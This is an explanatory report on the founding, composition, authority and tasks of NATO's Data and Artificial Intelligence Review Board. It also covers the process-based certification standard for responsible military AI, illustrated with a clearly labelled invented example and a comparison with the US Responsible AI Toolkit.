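# The creation of NATO's Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board in October 2022

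## NATO's AI principles and the ministers' decision of October 2022

On 13 October 2022, NATO defence ministers agreed to create a Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board (DARB), with one nominee from each member country. The board's purpose is to put into practice the six general principles for military AI that NATO had adopted a year earlier. Its first task was to write a certification standard for checking new AI and data projects.

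NATO calls its member countries Allies. It had 30 in October 2022 and has 32 now. The Allies decide by consensus, and their highest standing body is the North Atlantic Council, where each country has a representative. Defence ministers meet several times a year and agree or endorse policies that staff and committees have prepared.

### The NATO Enterprise and the Allies

The reach of the board's authority depends on a distinction, found throughout NATO's digital policies, between the Allies and the NATO Enterprise. A footnote to a 2021 data policy defines the Alliance as "the Allies and the NATO Enterprise". The Enterprise consists of NATO's own headquarters, military commands and agencies. Manfred Boudreaux-Dehmer, NATO's first chief information officer, said in a 2024 interview, *Leading the Digital Charge*, that it had more than 50 entities, including schools, training centres and research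 facilities. The Stack quotes a lower figure, 41 civil and military bodies, from NATO's 2020 advertisement for his post. The counts may differ because they treat subordinate units differently.

The Allies are the member countries, including their ministries and armed forces. Nearly all the troops, ships and aircraft that would fight under a NATO commander belong to them, and they choose their own software. NATO can instruct its own bodies, but it ordinarily cannot tell a national defence ministry which AI systems to buy or how to test them.

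The Alliance Digital Strategy of January 2026, for example, states that Enterprise entities "shall strive" to meet its objectives and shall apply its principles, while member countries "are advised and strongly encouraged" to align with them where appropriate (NATO, 2026). Member countries must align only when they join the shared networks that NATO sets up for consultation and for operations it leads, because forces on those networks must be able to work together from the start.

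The review board has the same two audiences. NATO announced it as a body to govern the responsible development and use of AI and data "across the NATO Enterprise". Allies may choose to use what the board produces, and the published summary of its establishment contains no similar exception for shared networks. The board's certification standard, once issued, would therefore apply to a tool that a NATO agency builds for analysing satellite images, while a member country's army that buys a comparable tool could decide whether to use the standard.

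### The AI Strategy of October 2021

AI entered NATO's formal planning in December 2019, when the Allies' leaders agreed a roadmap for seven "emerging and disruptive" technologies. The timeline in NATO's *Innovation and technology* (2026) lists data, AI and autonomy first among the seven. On 21 October 2021, defence ministers agreed to NATO's first AI strategy (NATO, 2021).

NATO published only a summary, and even that was unusual. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that David van Weel, then assistant secretary general for emerging security challenges, said in a webinar that December, "We are not known, at NATO, for publishing a lot."

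The strategy sets four aims for NATO and the Allies: to set an example of responsible use, to speed up the adoption of AI in ways that let their forces work together, to protect their own AI and their ability to innovate, and to guard against malicious use by others. NATO placed the work of putting its principles into practice under the third aim, protection, as a matter of security policy. This placement is slightly odd, since the principles matter just as much to how quickly and in what form NATO adopts AI.

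The core of the document is a list of six Principles of Responsible Use. They cover every type of AI application, from first development to use in the field. In plain terms they demand the following:

- Lawfulness: those who develop and use an AI application must keep to national and international law, including humanitarian law and human rights law where these apply.
- Responsibility and accountability: people must exercise appropriate judgement and care, and a human must be clearly responsible, so that someone can answer for what happens.
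- Explainability and traceability: an application must be understandable and transparent to an appropriate degree, with methods, sources and procedures that others can review.
- Reliability: an application must have an explicit, well-defined use, and testing must cover its safety, security and robustness in that use for its whole life cycle.
- Governability: operators must be able to interact with a system properly, detect unintended consequences, and disengage it or switch it off if it behaves in a way nobody intended.
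- Bias mitigation: developers and users must take active steps to minimise unintended bias in applications and in data sets.

Before NATO adopted its six principles, the US Department of Defense adopted five of its own, in February 2020. *Responsible and Ethical Military AI* (Stanley-Lockman, 2021) described how attention had since shifted from adopting the US principles to putting them into practice. Air & Space Forces Magazine noted that the two lists were similar, and saw NATO's plan to verify that people follow its principles as the main difference.

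NATO needed such a plan because several of the demands use terms that a project team cannot apply directly. An application must be "appropriately understandable", but the summary gives no test of what is appropriate, or for whom. An analyst who uses a tool to sort images, an officer who acts on the result and a lawyer who later reviews the decision may need different explanations. The summary also gives no test for "appropriate levels of judgment and care". In the strategy, NATO therefore undertook to "operationalise" the principles, or put them into practice, at every stage of a system's life. It also undertook to assess risks or impacts before deploying an AI capability, and assigned planned AI test centres to develop best practices for Allies. The summary mentions "new structures" in passing, but does not mention a review board.

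The principles are a shared commitment and do not replace any Ally's existing obligations under national or international law. NATO calls them a "baseline" for Allies and acknowledges that some already had national principles. The summary includes no procedure for when a member country departs from NATO's principles.

That gap has become less theoretical. *Europeanising NATO* (2026), a brief from the International Centre for Defence and Security (ICDS) in Estonia, recounts how Allies on both sides of the Atlantic had begun to converge on common principles, and how Europeans assumed that American policy, and the weapons they bought from the United States, would stay within them. In ICDS's view, the second Trump administration has since "cast aside many of the concerns" behind NATO's AI Strategy in favour of speed. That judgement concerns one Ally's national policy. NATO revised the strategy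 in July 2024 and still listed the same six principles on 30 November 2026.

NATO's own language has also shifted slightly. In 2021 the Allies and NATO committed to AI applications "in accordance with" the principles. In the 2026 digital strategy NATO called for faster and wider use of AI "with consideration for" them, which is a weaker phrase. The change may just be loose drafting in a document about digital services in general.

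### Data exploitation and the plan for a board

The ministers who endorsed the AI Strategy in October 2021 also endorsed a Data Exploitation Framework Policy. Data exploitation is NATO's term for collecting, managing, sharing and analysing data so that it supports decisions, with or without AI. Speaking in 2022 to an audience that included TechInformed, Nikos Loutas of NATO described the policy and the strategy as complementary.

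The policy treats data as a strategic resource for the whole Alliance, including data that NATO generates, data that member countries own and publicly available data. Its three goals are to equip people to get value from data, to establish coherent policies and processes, and to build a single logical data environment that is secure by design. The results NATO hoped for included more data sharing between Allies, better-quality data and better protection of personal information.

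Seven principles for handling data accompany these goals. Most concern general data management, such as treating data as a shared asset, registering it properly and keeping it interoperable. One of them, "Governed Analytics", connects the principles to AI. NATO took it from the AI Strategy to help people who use data to develop analytical models and algorithms comply with the six Principles of Responsible Use. Bias in a data set carries over into a model that learns from it, and nobody can trace how a model came to its output without knowing where its data came from. A body charged with the responsible use of AI would therefore have to concern itself with data as well, which is probably why "data" comes first in the board's name. The board kept the word in its name after February 2023, when ministers endorsed a report in which NATO stopped counting data as a separate emerging technology,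 reasoning that its work on data exploitation and digital transformation, among other things, already covered the subject well enough.

Van Weel had already announced plans for a data and AI review board on 27 October 2021, six days after ministers agreed the AI Strategy. He told journalists at a round table that the board would have representatives from all member countries. Its job would be to ensure the "operationalization" of the strategy, according to C4ISRNET's *NATO ups the ante on disruptive tech, artificial intelligence* (2021). Van Weel said the principles were all great, but "they only mean something" if NATO could translate them into how people develop and then use the technology.

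According to C4ISRNET, van Weel also wanted the board to act as a quasi "Chief Data Officer", making sure that the alliance's data, wherever it came from, was stored securely and handled under the agreed principles. The role was meant to address countries' reluctance to hand over military data. Van Weel called the arrangement "step one" towards the trust that would make Allies want to share.

Six weeks later, at the December webinar, van Weel went further, saying that principles "need to be verifiable" and that developers need to build them in from the first idea to delivery. This time he described a network of test centres located with universities, where Allies developing AI together could verify it against NATO's protocols and standards. The centres were to belong to the Defence Innovation Accelerator for the North Atlantic (DIANA), an agency for working with technology companies that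 was being set up at the same time. The two sets of remarks suggest that the board would settle how to apply the principles and the test centres would examine actual systems, but NATO had not yet published a text assigning these roles.

### The decision of 13 October 2022

Ministers considered the board a year later, at a meeting in Brussels that CADE's *NATO establishes review board to govern responsible use of AI* dates to 12 and 13 October 2022. Besides the certification standard, NATO expected the board to provide a place to exchange best practices and to guide innovators and military users while systems were still in development. NATO was already piloting AI in cyber defence, climate change and imagery analysis, so the board had existing projects it could review.

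On the same day, NATO issued a longer text, the *Summary of the establishment of the Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board* (2022). It is about a page long, with sections headed introduction, functions and composition, and is the main public source on the board's purpose. The title implies that ministers had a fuller document, as they did with the AI Strategy, but the summary does not identify one.

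The summary omits one part of van Weel's sketch. It covers responsible AI, toolkits for projects, and self-assessments by those who run AI and data work, but not the secure storage of data or a role like that of a chief data officer. NATO either dropped the idea during the intervening year or left it out of the public version.

NATO has described the ministers' role in two ways. In its announcement it said they "agreed to establish" the board, but on its current topic page it says they endorsed its establishment. NATO was more specific about a data plan that ministers dealt with at the same meeting, stating that the North Atlantic Council agreed it and the defence ministers endorsed it. The board may well have gone through the same two steps.

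Ministers dealt with three other measures alongside the board. The broadest was NATO's first digital transformation vision, which leaders had called for in the Strategic Concept they adopted in Madrid that June. Under the vision, the Alliance should be able by 2030 to run operations that combine land, sea, air, space and cyberspace, connect its systems across all of these, see more of what is happening around it, and base political consultation and decisions on data. A later technical paper by NATO (2024) quotes the vision on a "digital backbone", a federation of networks meant to carry data in both directions between the Enterprise and the Allies' national systems. In its strategy for carrying out the vision, NATO called for much more sharing of data, including data for training AI models, "while respecting" the Principles of Responsible Use.

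The data plan named the areas in which NATO wanted to apply advanced analysis first. There were eight:

- awareness of events in cyberspace
- analysis of publicly available information
- assessment of resilience
- geospatial analysis
- automation of archives and information management
- analysis of space
- awareness of events at sea
- multi-domain operations

The list set priorities but did not rule out other projects. It gives a fair idea of the work the board's guidance would apply to. Much of this is office work or intelligence analysis rather than the weapons that dominate public debate about military AI.

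### The Autonomy Implementation Plan

The remaining measure, NATO's first Autonomy Implementation Plan, does involve weapons. It concerns autonomous systems, such as drones that can carry out parts of a task without an operator's direction. According to the published summary, NATO wants Allies to share an understanding of what autonomy is, and their forces to be able to deploy one another's systems together and to exercise with them regularly. It also wants public trust and clear routes for bringing AI-enabled systems into use in line with the Principles of Responsible Use and international law.

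In the summary, NATO undertook to align with the guiding principles on lethal autonomous weapons that the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty restricting weapons that cause excessive or indiscriminate harm, had endorsed in 2019. It adopted no rules of its own on these weapons in that document. The principles affirm that international humanitarian law applies fully to all weapons systems and that the convention is an appropriate place to deal with autonomous ones.

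In the next paragraph of the autonomy plan, NATO commits to operationalise its six principles as they apply to AI-enabled autonomous systems, "including through" the DARB. This work is "in addition and complementary to" whatever states agree under the convention. The board is one channel among others, which the paragraph does not name. The commitment covers only autonomous systems that use AI, which leaves out machines that follow fixed rules. It concerns the application of principles, with no mention of a power to approve or stop a weapon. The summary of the board's establishment, published for the same meeting, does not contain the words "autonomous" or "weapon", so the link between the board and autonomous systems rests on the autonomy plan alone.

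## Who sits on the board and where it stands within NATO

Each Ally nominates one person to the DARB. Under the rule NATO published in October 2022, nominees may come from government, academia, the private sector or civil society, and they bring expertise in AI from a relevant field. NATO's examples are computer science, data analytics, engineering, the humanities, law, philosophy and the social sciences.

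NATO has not said whether every Ally has filled its seat. Governments may nominate people from outside their own ministries, but the published text does not require them to, and it has no provision for balancing the board's membership as a whole. All 32 governments could nominate defence officials and still comply with the rule. The text also does not specify how long nominees serve or what they should do if they have a commercial interest in military AI. Such conflicts of interest could well arise, since governments may nominate people from the private sector and NATO wants companies to use the board's certification standard.

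### Who has taken part

When the board first met, on 7 February 2023, NATO (2023) described its members as nominated representatives of the Allies and of Finland and Sweden, together with NATO experts. They included lawyers, engineers, military personnel and ethics specialists. Finland and Sweden were then "invitees", countries that the Allies had asked to join but whose membership had not yet taken effect. Finland became a member in April 2023 and Sweden in March 2024, so both now nominate representatives on the same basis as the other Allies.

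The composition rule of October 2022 provides only for national nominees, so it does not account for the NATO experts. Including them makes practical sense because NATO's own bodies are supposed to comply with the certification standard, and their staff know which projects it has to fit. NATO did not say whether these experts have the same standing as the nominees or only advise them, nor did it say how many people come from each profession.

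No list of the board's members appears to be public. NATO did not name any nominee or chair in the founding summary, in its announcement of the first meeting or on its topic page as updated on 30 November 2026. On the same topic page, NATO does name the chairs of the Transatlantic Quantum Community, a newer group for cooperation on quantum technology. Denmark and the United Kingdom have chaired it in the past, and the Netherlands has chaired it since May 2026, with Canada as vice-chair.

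The best evidence of how a country uses its seat comes from Britain, where the defence ministry consults a panel of outside experts on AI ethics. The UK Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2023) for April record that ministry representatives were attending the DARB, which was then setting up subgroups on AI. By September the ministry's Defence AI and Autonomy Unit, a policy team, had contributed to the board's work, according to the minutes of the panel's next meeting. The plural "representatives" suggests that a country can send more people than its one nominee, at least to subgroups, though the wording may just be loose. The minutes do not name the British nominee.

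National work also influences the board through routes other than formal membership. In January 2024 the British panel noted that a responsible AI toolkit published by the United States was informing the DARB's work (UK Ministry of Defence). In the founding summary, NATO had already expected the board and its subgroups to keep in touch with people across defence and with civilian initiatives on responsible AI.

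### Between an expert panel and a committee of officials

The DARB falls between an independent expert panel and an ordinary NATO committee, in which diplomats or officials present their countries' positions. Governments choose the nominees, though a member such as a university lawyer may speak freely. NATO's wording leaves some doubt about which of the two the board resembles more. NATO used "national nominees" in the founding summary, "nominated representatives" in the February 2023 announcement, and "Allied representatives" on the current topic page. A representative normally speaks for a country and a nominee need not, but the change in wording may be only editorial.

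NATO had already used a different model in July 2020, when the secretary general, Jens Stoltenberg, set up an Advisory Group on Emerging and Disruptive Technologies. Its 12 members were external experts from the private sector and academia, so most Allies had no national in the group. Its remit was also much broader than the board's, covering the adoption of new technologies in general as well as education, finance and the conditions in which technology companies grow.

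The group's work is easier to follow than the board's because outsiders can compare the group's advice with what NATO did next. The group published its first annual report in March 2021, calling for a network of innovation centres and new ways to finance innovation, among other things. Three months later, NATO's leaders agreed to launch the accelerator DIANA and the NATO Innovation Fund, which invests in start-ups. Both plans had been taking shape since mid-2020, so the report does not fully explain the decision.

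NATO also published the members' biographies. One member, Dr Frincke, helped to lead Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States and had worked at the US National Security Agency from 2011 to 2020. "External" members were therefore external to NATO, but could have had long careers in government. The two bodies may differ more in who picked their members and how much the public can find out about them than in the sort of people they contain.

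There is a good argument for letting governments choose the board's members. Allies adopt the board's products voluntarily, and a nominee who has helped to write a toolkit can press for it at home. In autumn 2022 Mircea Geoană, then NATO's deputy secretary general, told a conference of data and AI officials that "we cannot tell nations what to do or not to do". He urged the officials to use NATO to develop standards and shape the ethical side of new technology (NATO). A board with a seat for every country suits that purpose better than a dozen experts chosen in Brussels would.

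Letting defence ministries pick members probably reduces scrutiny, since people have less reason to criticise a ministry that picked them. The British panel shows how a government can try to protect criticism in a body it appoints. At the April 2023 meeting one member, Peter Lee of the University of Portsmouth, insisted that members had to keep their independence and should not answer for the ministry's actions, and the chair agreed. After the House of Lords recommended more openness, the ministry began publishing the panel's terms of reference, membership and minutes on a page titled *Ministry of Defence AI Ethics Advisory Panel*. However, it blanked out much of the April minutes, and the panel has no power to make decisions. NATO has not published a comparable assurance of independence for the DARB's nominees.

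### The Digital Policy Committee

On its topic page of November 2026, NATO names the Digital Policy Committee as its lead committee for AI, quantum technologies and next-generation communication networks. The North Atlantic Council created the committee in 1996 as the C3 Board. C3 stands for "consultation, command and control", which covers the systems that Allies use to confer and to direct their forces. The Council approved the new name in December 2023, according to NATO's *Digital Policy Committee (DPC)*.

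The committee follows the ordinary committee model, which the DARB departs from. Its members are senior national representatives and representatives of NATO's strategic commands and other interested NATO bodies. It meets twice a year to set objectives and decide on key policies. Between those meetings, national representatives meet regularly to agree policy and check progress, and a NATO Digital Staff prepares the work.

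The committee's responsibility for AI seems to have grown after NATO created the board. In January 2024 NATO listed six areas in which the committee gave policy and technical advice. The list did not name AI but implicitly included it under "relevant emerging and disruptive technologies". NATO has not published when the committee took the lead on AI. Whatever arrangement ministers made for the board in 2022 may therefore have changed.

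NATO's topic page lists the DARB separately from the committees that support innovation, which it gives as the Council, the Committee of National Armaments Directors and the Digital Policy Committee. The board appears in the next paragraph, alongside the Transatlantic Quantum Community, among groups that bring together people from the public, private and academic sectors. NATO calls it "the focal point" of its efforts to govern the responsible development and use of AI, but that phrase does not define the board's authority. A plausible reading is that the Digital Policy Committee makes AI policy and the board supplies specialist material on responsible use, though NATO has not confirmed this.

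It is also unclear whether the board reports to the committee. In January 2024 NATO named nine panels and teams under the committee, one of them on data exploitation, and the DARB was not among them. This is weak evidence that the board sits outside the committee, because NATO introduced the list with "including" and may have left some groups out.

The Alliance Digital Strategy of January 2026 does not mention the DARB, so it does not clarify the board's place within NATO. It makes the Digital Policy Committee responsible for updating the strategy, keeping its implementation plan current and reporting progress to the Council. The committee must also consult regularly with the Military Committee, NATO's senior military body. An appendix describes a hierarchy of strategies, policies, directives and technical standards, backed by a compliance mechanism. A certification standard for responsible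 AI would fit into that hierarchy, but the appendix does not mention one.

### Who is responsible for data

NATO has been much more explicit about data. The Council approved the Data Strategy for the Alliance in February 2025, and NATO released a public version on 30 April. Its main target is for Allies and the NATO Enterprise to be able to use one another's well-organised, good-quality data by 2030. To do this, they are building an Alliance Data Sharing Ecosystem, a framework for giving one another secure access to data and AI models while each Ally keeps control of its own. Users are to move from isolated data stores to shared spaces, with linked catalogues that show what data exists.

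In the strategy, NATO divides the work of governing data as follows:

- The Digital Policy Committee guides and directs data management across the Alliance.
- The NATO Information Management Authority, when it meets in its "Alliance format", acts as a council of chief data officers. Allies' data officers work together there and oversee how NATO's data policies, architectures and standards are carried out.
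- The Office of the NATO Chief Information Officer is responsible for implementing the strategy within the NATO Enterprise.
- The Information Management Authority also has an "Enterprise format", in which it works with the owners of NATO data to build in controls.

NATO encourages each Ally to set up its own data governance board. The public text describes no role for the DARB. Van Weel had once linked the title of chief data officer with the DARB, but the title is now attached to the Information Management Authority.

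This leaves the board with a narrower interest in data than its name suggests. NATO announced in February 2023 that the certification standard would also apply to data exploitation. If a NATO agency trained a model on satellite images, the data authorities would set the rules for labelling, storing and sharing the images, while the board's standard would presumably cover whether the project team had checked them for bias. Both sets of rules would concern the quality of the same data, and NATO has not publicly explained how they fit together.

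The connection between data policy and the AI principles has also become harder to see. Under the 2025 strategy's seven new principles, data should be discoverable, accessible, trusted, regulated, interoperable and curated, shared, and secure. None refers to responsible AI the way "Governed Analytics" did in the 2021 policy. However, the "regulated" principle requires compliance with approved NATO policies, which would bring in the AI principles indirectly.

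NATO's earlier data exploitation plan, from October 2022, may have given the board a clearer place in the organization. NATO said the plan set out "Alliance roles & responsibilities", but left these out of the public version.

### Terms of reference and staff support

NATO has not published the board's full terms of reference, its reporting line or its decision-making rule. The public summary of NATO's revised AI strategy of July 2024 does not name the board.

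These gaps affect how much power the board has. In the founding summary, NATO expects its own bodies to ensure compliance with the certification standard "once issued", but doesn't specify who issues it. If the board can issue it alone, its nominees, some of whom may work for companies or universities, can bind NATO's agencies. If the Digital Policy Committee or the Council must approve the standard first, the board only drafts it, and governments can review it again before it is issued. The decision rule also matters, because a single nominee can hold up a standard if the board works by consensus.

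Nikos Loutas, then head of NATO's data and AI policy unit, told the news agency Anadolu that the board provides guidance, sets limits and helps Allies exchange information, according to the Philippine News Agency's *NATO's AI strategy focuses on responsible use*. The founding summary does not mention a separate power to set limits, so Loutas may have been referring to the certification standard.

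The board presumably relies on headquarters staff to prepare its meetings, and these staff seem to have come from the former Innovation, Hybrid and Cyber Division. Nguyen (2024), the division's adviser on data and AI, presented the board's aims in *Responsible AI and data exploitation at NATO*, a briefing under the division's name. Loutas's unit belonged to the same division and coordinated NATO's adoption of AI in line with the Principles of Responsible Use, according to the Warsaw Security Forum's *Nikos Loutas*. The unit is therefore a likely home for the board's secretariat, though this is not stated in either source.

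The arrangement may have changed. By October 2025, Loutas was director of innovation in a different division, Defence Industry, Innovation and Armaments, according to the Royal Higher Institute for Defence's *Biography Nikolaos Loutas* (2025). NATO headquarters also has a Responsible AI Officer, whose job is to help NATO adopt AI quickly through responsible practices. The officer's conference biography, Isdefe's *Juan Ignacio del Valle*, does not mention the board.

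## The board's tasks in responsible AI and data exploitation

In the founding summary, NATO gave the DARB three aims. The board should build trust among the public, innovators, military users and the wider international community. It should guide the adoption of responsible AI by turning the six Principles of Responsible Use into standards and best practices that the NATO Enterprise and the Allies can share. It should also act as a forum where they can exchange views and learn from each other's projects.

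NATO also said the board must not raise "unnecessary barriers" to adopting AI "at the speed of relevance", military jargon for fast enough to matter. NATO reasons that responsible practice makes systems safer and more reliable, and so gives its forces an advantage over competitors. That may often be true, but a test that reassures the public can also delay a tool that soldiers want now. NATO did not say how the board should choose in such a case, or what makes a barrier unnecessary.

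### Who does what, and what is binding

NATO divided the board's work into producing toolkits, guiding practice inside NATO and supporting Allies. The board and its subgroups write the toolkits, and the certification standard is one of the main products. NATO wanted them to base the standard on experience from actual projects, comments from Enterprise staff and good practice elsewhere, including companies, universities and civil society.

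Inside NATO, those who own AI and data exploitation projects, or lead a particular use of the technology, "will periodically complete self-assessments" of how far they follow the principles. Enterprise "stakeholders" will ensure compliance with the certification standard "once issued". The self-assessments carry no such condition, so they could have begun before the standard was issued. NATO did not publish how often project owners must complete the self-assessments, who reads them or what happens when one reveals a problem.

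The word "stakeholders" is also vague. It could mean the project owner, the head of the agency that employs the owner, or a separate office. If it means the project owner, the same person both assesses the project and ensures that it complies.

The public summary doesn't mention any power for the board to stop or delay a project, demand documents or test a system, though a fuller, unpublished text may include such powers. As described there, the board guides projects but leaves decisions about them to others. The head of an agency could presumably still halt a project, citing the board's guidance.

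The toolkits and recommended practices are voluntary for Allies. The board collects information from its work with the Enterprise and passes it on to Allies, but Allies have no matching duty to report on their own systems. An Ally's army could therefore use a NATO agency's questionnaire on its own targeting software without telling the board that the software exists. This limits what the board can learn about the most sensitive uses of AI.

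When the board first met in February 2023, NATO said the standard would help "industries and institutions across the Alliance" check new projects, a wider audience than the one in the summary. Neither document places a duty on companies, but the standard might still bind them through procurement. A NATO agency that must comply with the standard would probably need evidence from its suppliers, and could write that requirement into its contracts. NATO has not described such an arrangement.

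By May 2024, NATO staff were emphasising assessment slightly more. Nguyen added "assessments" to the list of what the board would translate the principles into, and said NATO was speeding up responsible adoption partly through requests for assessments of AI and data applications. Nguyen's slides do not identify who makes the requests or who carries out the assessments.

### Why NATO chose a process standard

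NATO specified that the certification standard would be a process standard, which sets out the steps a project team should take, such as testing a tool in the conditions where people will use it. A performance standard instead sets a result that the product must reach, such as finding 90% of the vehicles in a set of images.

NATO gave no reason for the choice in the summary, but a few are easy to infer. Its pilot projects were so varied that no single accuracy figure would make sense for all of them. In one project a false alarm wastes a minute of an analyst's time, while in another it might start a military response. Technology also changes quickly, and NATO asked the board to adapt to it. A fixed accuracy figure from 2023 could soon be too low, while an instruction to test in realistic conditions would still be useful. Several of the principles also concern people's behavior, such as whether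 they exercise care or take steps to reduce bias, which is hard to express as a score for a product.

The British government made a similar choice for AI Management Essentials, a civilian tool. According to RAi UK's *Frameworks and Toolkits for Assuring Responsible AI* (2025), it is a structured questionnaire about how an organisation manages AI and does not assess the organisation's products.

Calling NATO's document a "certification" standard is a little confusing, because certification usually means that an independent body has confirmed that something meets a standard. NATO named no certifier in the summary, so a certificate might only be a declaration by the project's own managers.

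### A worked example: finding vehicles in snow

This example is invented, including its numbers. A NATO agency trains a model to find vehicles in aerial images, so that analysts know where to look first. In tests, the model finds 92% of vehicles in clear weather but only 71% in snow, so it misses vehicles more than three times as often in snow.

An average can hide this weakness. If nine out of ten vehicles in the test images appear in clear weather, the overall detection rate is 0.9 × 92% + 0.1 × 71% = 89.9%. The tool would meet a performance standard that requires at least 85% overall, but not one that requires at least 85% in each type of weather.

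The table shows what each kind of standard might include under NATO's six principles. The questions and thresholds are also invented, not taken from NATO's standard.

| Principle | Process standard | Performance standard |
|---|---|---|
| Lawfulness | Has a lawyer reviewed the intended use, and will a lawyer review it again if the use changes from mapping traffic to choosing targets? | No obvious numerical test. |
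| Responsibility and accountability | Who accepted the risk of using the tool in snow, and who checks its results before anyone acts on them? | Do analysts confirm 100% of detections before they send a report? |
| Explainability and traceability | Did the team record where the training images came from, who labelled them and how many show snow? | Can a reviewer trace every detection to an image and a version of the model? |
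| Reliability | Did the team define the conditions of use, test the tool in each of them and justify its own minimum detection rate? | Does the tool find at least 85% of vehicles in each type of weather? |
| Governability | Is there a procedure for noticing poor results and switching the tool off? | Does the tool warn the operator about at least 95% of images that it cannot handle well? |
| Bias mitigation | Did the team check whether some conditions are rare in the training images, and try to correct this? | Is the gap between the best and worst conditions below 10 percentage points? |

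Bias here means a systematic difference in how well the tool works between groups of people or types of weather. The tool has a gap of 21 percentage points, so it fails the performance tests for both reliability and bias mitigation.

The tool could still meet the process standard, but the team would have to record the weakness, look for the cause, name someone who accepts the remaining risk and tell analysts to search snowy images themselves. The tool would find no more vehicles than before, but its users would know when not to rely on it. For estimating how busy a depot is over a whole winter, 71% may be fine, but relying on it to tell a convoy that the road ahead is clear could be fatal.

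A performance standard would keep the tool out of winter use until it improved, but the standard would catch only the faults its writers had thought to measure. Neither 92% nor 71% measures how often the tool mistakes a shed for a vehicle, for instance, so the standard would need a separate limit on false alarms. A process standard would require the team to explain whether missed vehicles or false alarms are worse for its users, and why.

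A process standard could also combine the two approaches by requiring the team to set a minimum detection rate for each condition before testing and to explain any result below it. This would make it harder for the team to see a result of 71% and then decide it was acceptable.

### What a questionnaire can look like: the US toolkit

The US Department of Defense's *Responsible AI Toolkit* is a public example of this approach. The British advisory panel noted in 2024 that the toolkit informed the DARB's work. The department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) announced it in November 2023. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon developing 'Responsible AI' guides for defense, intelligence, interagency* described it as "essentially an interactive online checklist" and reported plans to develop a version for allies.

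The toolkit has six stages, from identifying the relevant laws and risks to monitoring the system once it is in use. The department tagged each question with the roles it concerns, so that a lawyer and a programmer can see different lists. It marked some questions as gates, which a team should deal with before moving to the next stage. Project teams often have to define the gates more precisely, including any performance thresholds, because they know best what suits their case. This is close to the combination of process and performance described above.

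The snow problem would come up several times in the questionnaire, the US Department of Defense's *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle*. Early on, the team must list every situation and condition it expects, which should bring up snow before anyone trains a model. Later, the team must say whether the data represent the place of use, whether it may have collected too few examples of some classes, and whether there is a process for stopping the system or returning to an earlier version.

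The team would also write a "statement of concern", a one- or two-sentence note that it tracks for the rest of the project. The US Department of Defense asks for an estimate of each concern's likelihood and impact, and for ways to reduce the problem. For governability, the toolkit points to software that detects when an input differs from a model's training data. Such software might warn an analyst that the vehicle detector can't handle a snowy image.

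The American toolkit is voluntary and has no legal or policy authority, but a team can use its answers as evidence in reviews that do. For example, the department's directive on autonomy in weapons requires projects to show that they have plans to remain consistent with its ethical principles. NATO's own bodies, by contrast, must comply with the certification standard, but NATO has not publicly described a review in which someone would examine their answers.

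Between February and August 2026, CDAO renamed the Responsible AI Toolkit the AI Assurance Toolkit. "Responsible AI best practices" became "AI assurance best practices", and a reference to "ethical considerations" disappeared. The description kept the department's AI Ethical Principles and still presented the toolkit as a means of self-evaluation, so the change may be mostly in wording.

The new language was already in use in September 2025, when Johnson (2025), then the department's chief of Responsible AI, presented the toolkit that way in *Operationalizing AI Assurance*. In January 2026, a new US military AI strategy gave responsible AI a different emphasis. According to *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, responsible AI under the strategy means using models without usage policies that might limit lawful military applications.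 The renaming fits this shift, though CDAO may have had other reasons for it. CDAO itself has since become the Super Intelligence Office, Vincent (2026) reports in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*.

### The data half of the remit

Despite the board's name, the founding summary contains little about data. NATO used the term "data exploitation" in it only once, when requiring leaders of such projects to complete self-assessments. The toolkits and the certification standard are all for "responsible AI". NATO included data exploitation in the standard's scope only in the February 2023 announcement, where it also promised quality controls. It may have widened the standard in the intervening four months, or may have intended the wider scope from the start and left it out of a short text.

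The extension makes sense for projects that will eventually supply data to an AI system. In the vehicle example, the weakness in snow may have begun with the image archive, before anyone chose a model. If most of the images date from summer, adding winter images may help more than improving the algorithm. Nguyen listed a lack of available, good-quality data among NATO's main challenges with AI, and called for better quality controls and registration of data. The US questionnaire also has many questions about data, covering how people collected and labelled it, whether it is out of date, who has access to it and whether the team records changes to it.

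It is less clear how the standard would apply to a data project with no AI in it. If a NATO command combined ship positions with port records in a searchable database, lawfulness, accountability and traceability would apply easily, and the team could check whether the records covered some ports better than others. But the requirement that operators be able to disengage a system that behaves in unintended ways means little for a database. NATO still requires data project teams to assess their work against the same six principles, which it wrote for AI applications. The US Department of Defense more cautiously described its toolkit as adaptable to "many" data analytics projects.

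The board could deal with this by marking which questions apply to data projects or by writing a shorter questionnaire for them. Otherwise, teams would have to answer questions that do not fit their work, which would encourage them to fill in forms without thinking.

### Is self-assessment enough?

The main risk in the design is that project teams fill in forms without thinking. A team that wants its project to succeed may report that it has considered bias after only a short meeting about it. RAi UK, a publicly funded research programme, found this weakness in many toolkits for responsible AI. It warned of a false sense of security through "checkbox compliance" and of a lack of meaningful measures beyond self-assessment. The exercise can become a formality if organisations don't make the toolkit part of their normal work, and if they start too late, the problems they find are expensive to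 fix.

These conclusions come from the programme's own projects and an online workshop in April 2025 with people from government, industry and research. They are informed opinion about mostly civilian tools. RAi UK itself complained that there is little evidence on how organisations use such toolkits or whether the toolkits work.

In one of its projects, delivery managers at the software company Kainos used a set of cards with questions about responsible innovation, and researchers surveyed them weekly for eight weeks. The managers generally welcomed the cards but worried about the extra time. The cards prompted teams to ask whether AI was the right tool at all, which is some evidence that questions can change how a team thinks even when nobody outside checks the answers. However, the trial relied on the managers' own reports and did not show that their products became safer.

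The American experience is less encouraging. In the summer of 2025, GAO asked 10 parts of the Department of Defense about one AI project each. Four replied that their offices had not identified operational risks, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's outputs, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). The toolkit had been public for well over a year by then. GAO cautioned that 10 cases cannot represent the whole department, and it is not clear how many of the teams had used the toolkit. Even so, these are basic questions, and it took an outside auditor to reveal that some teams could not answer them.

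NATO might still have settled for self-assessment for several reasons. One is the instruction to avoid unnecessary barriers, since outside reviews take time and need qualified staff. By February 2026, the US division for responsible AI had filled only three of its 10 posts (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*). A board of national nominees would struggle to inspect every project in an organisation with dozens of separate bodies. The people who build a tool also know it best, and may be more open about its faults if admitting them does not automatically stop their work.

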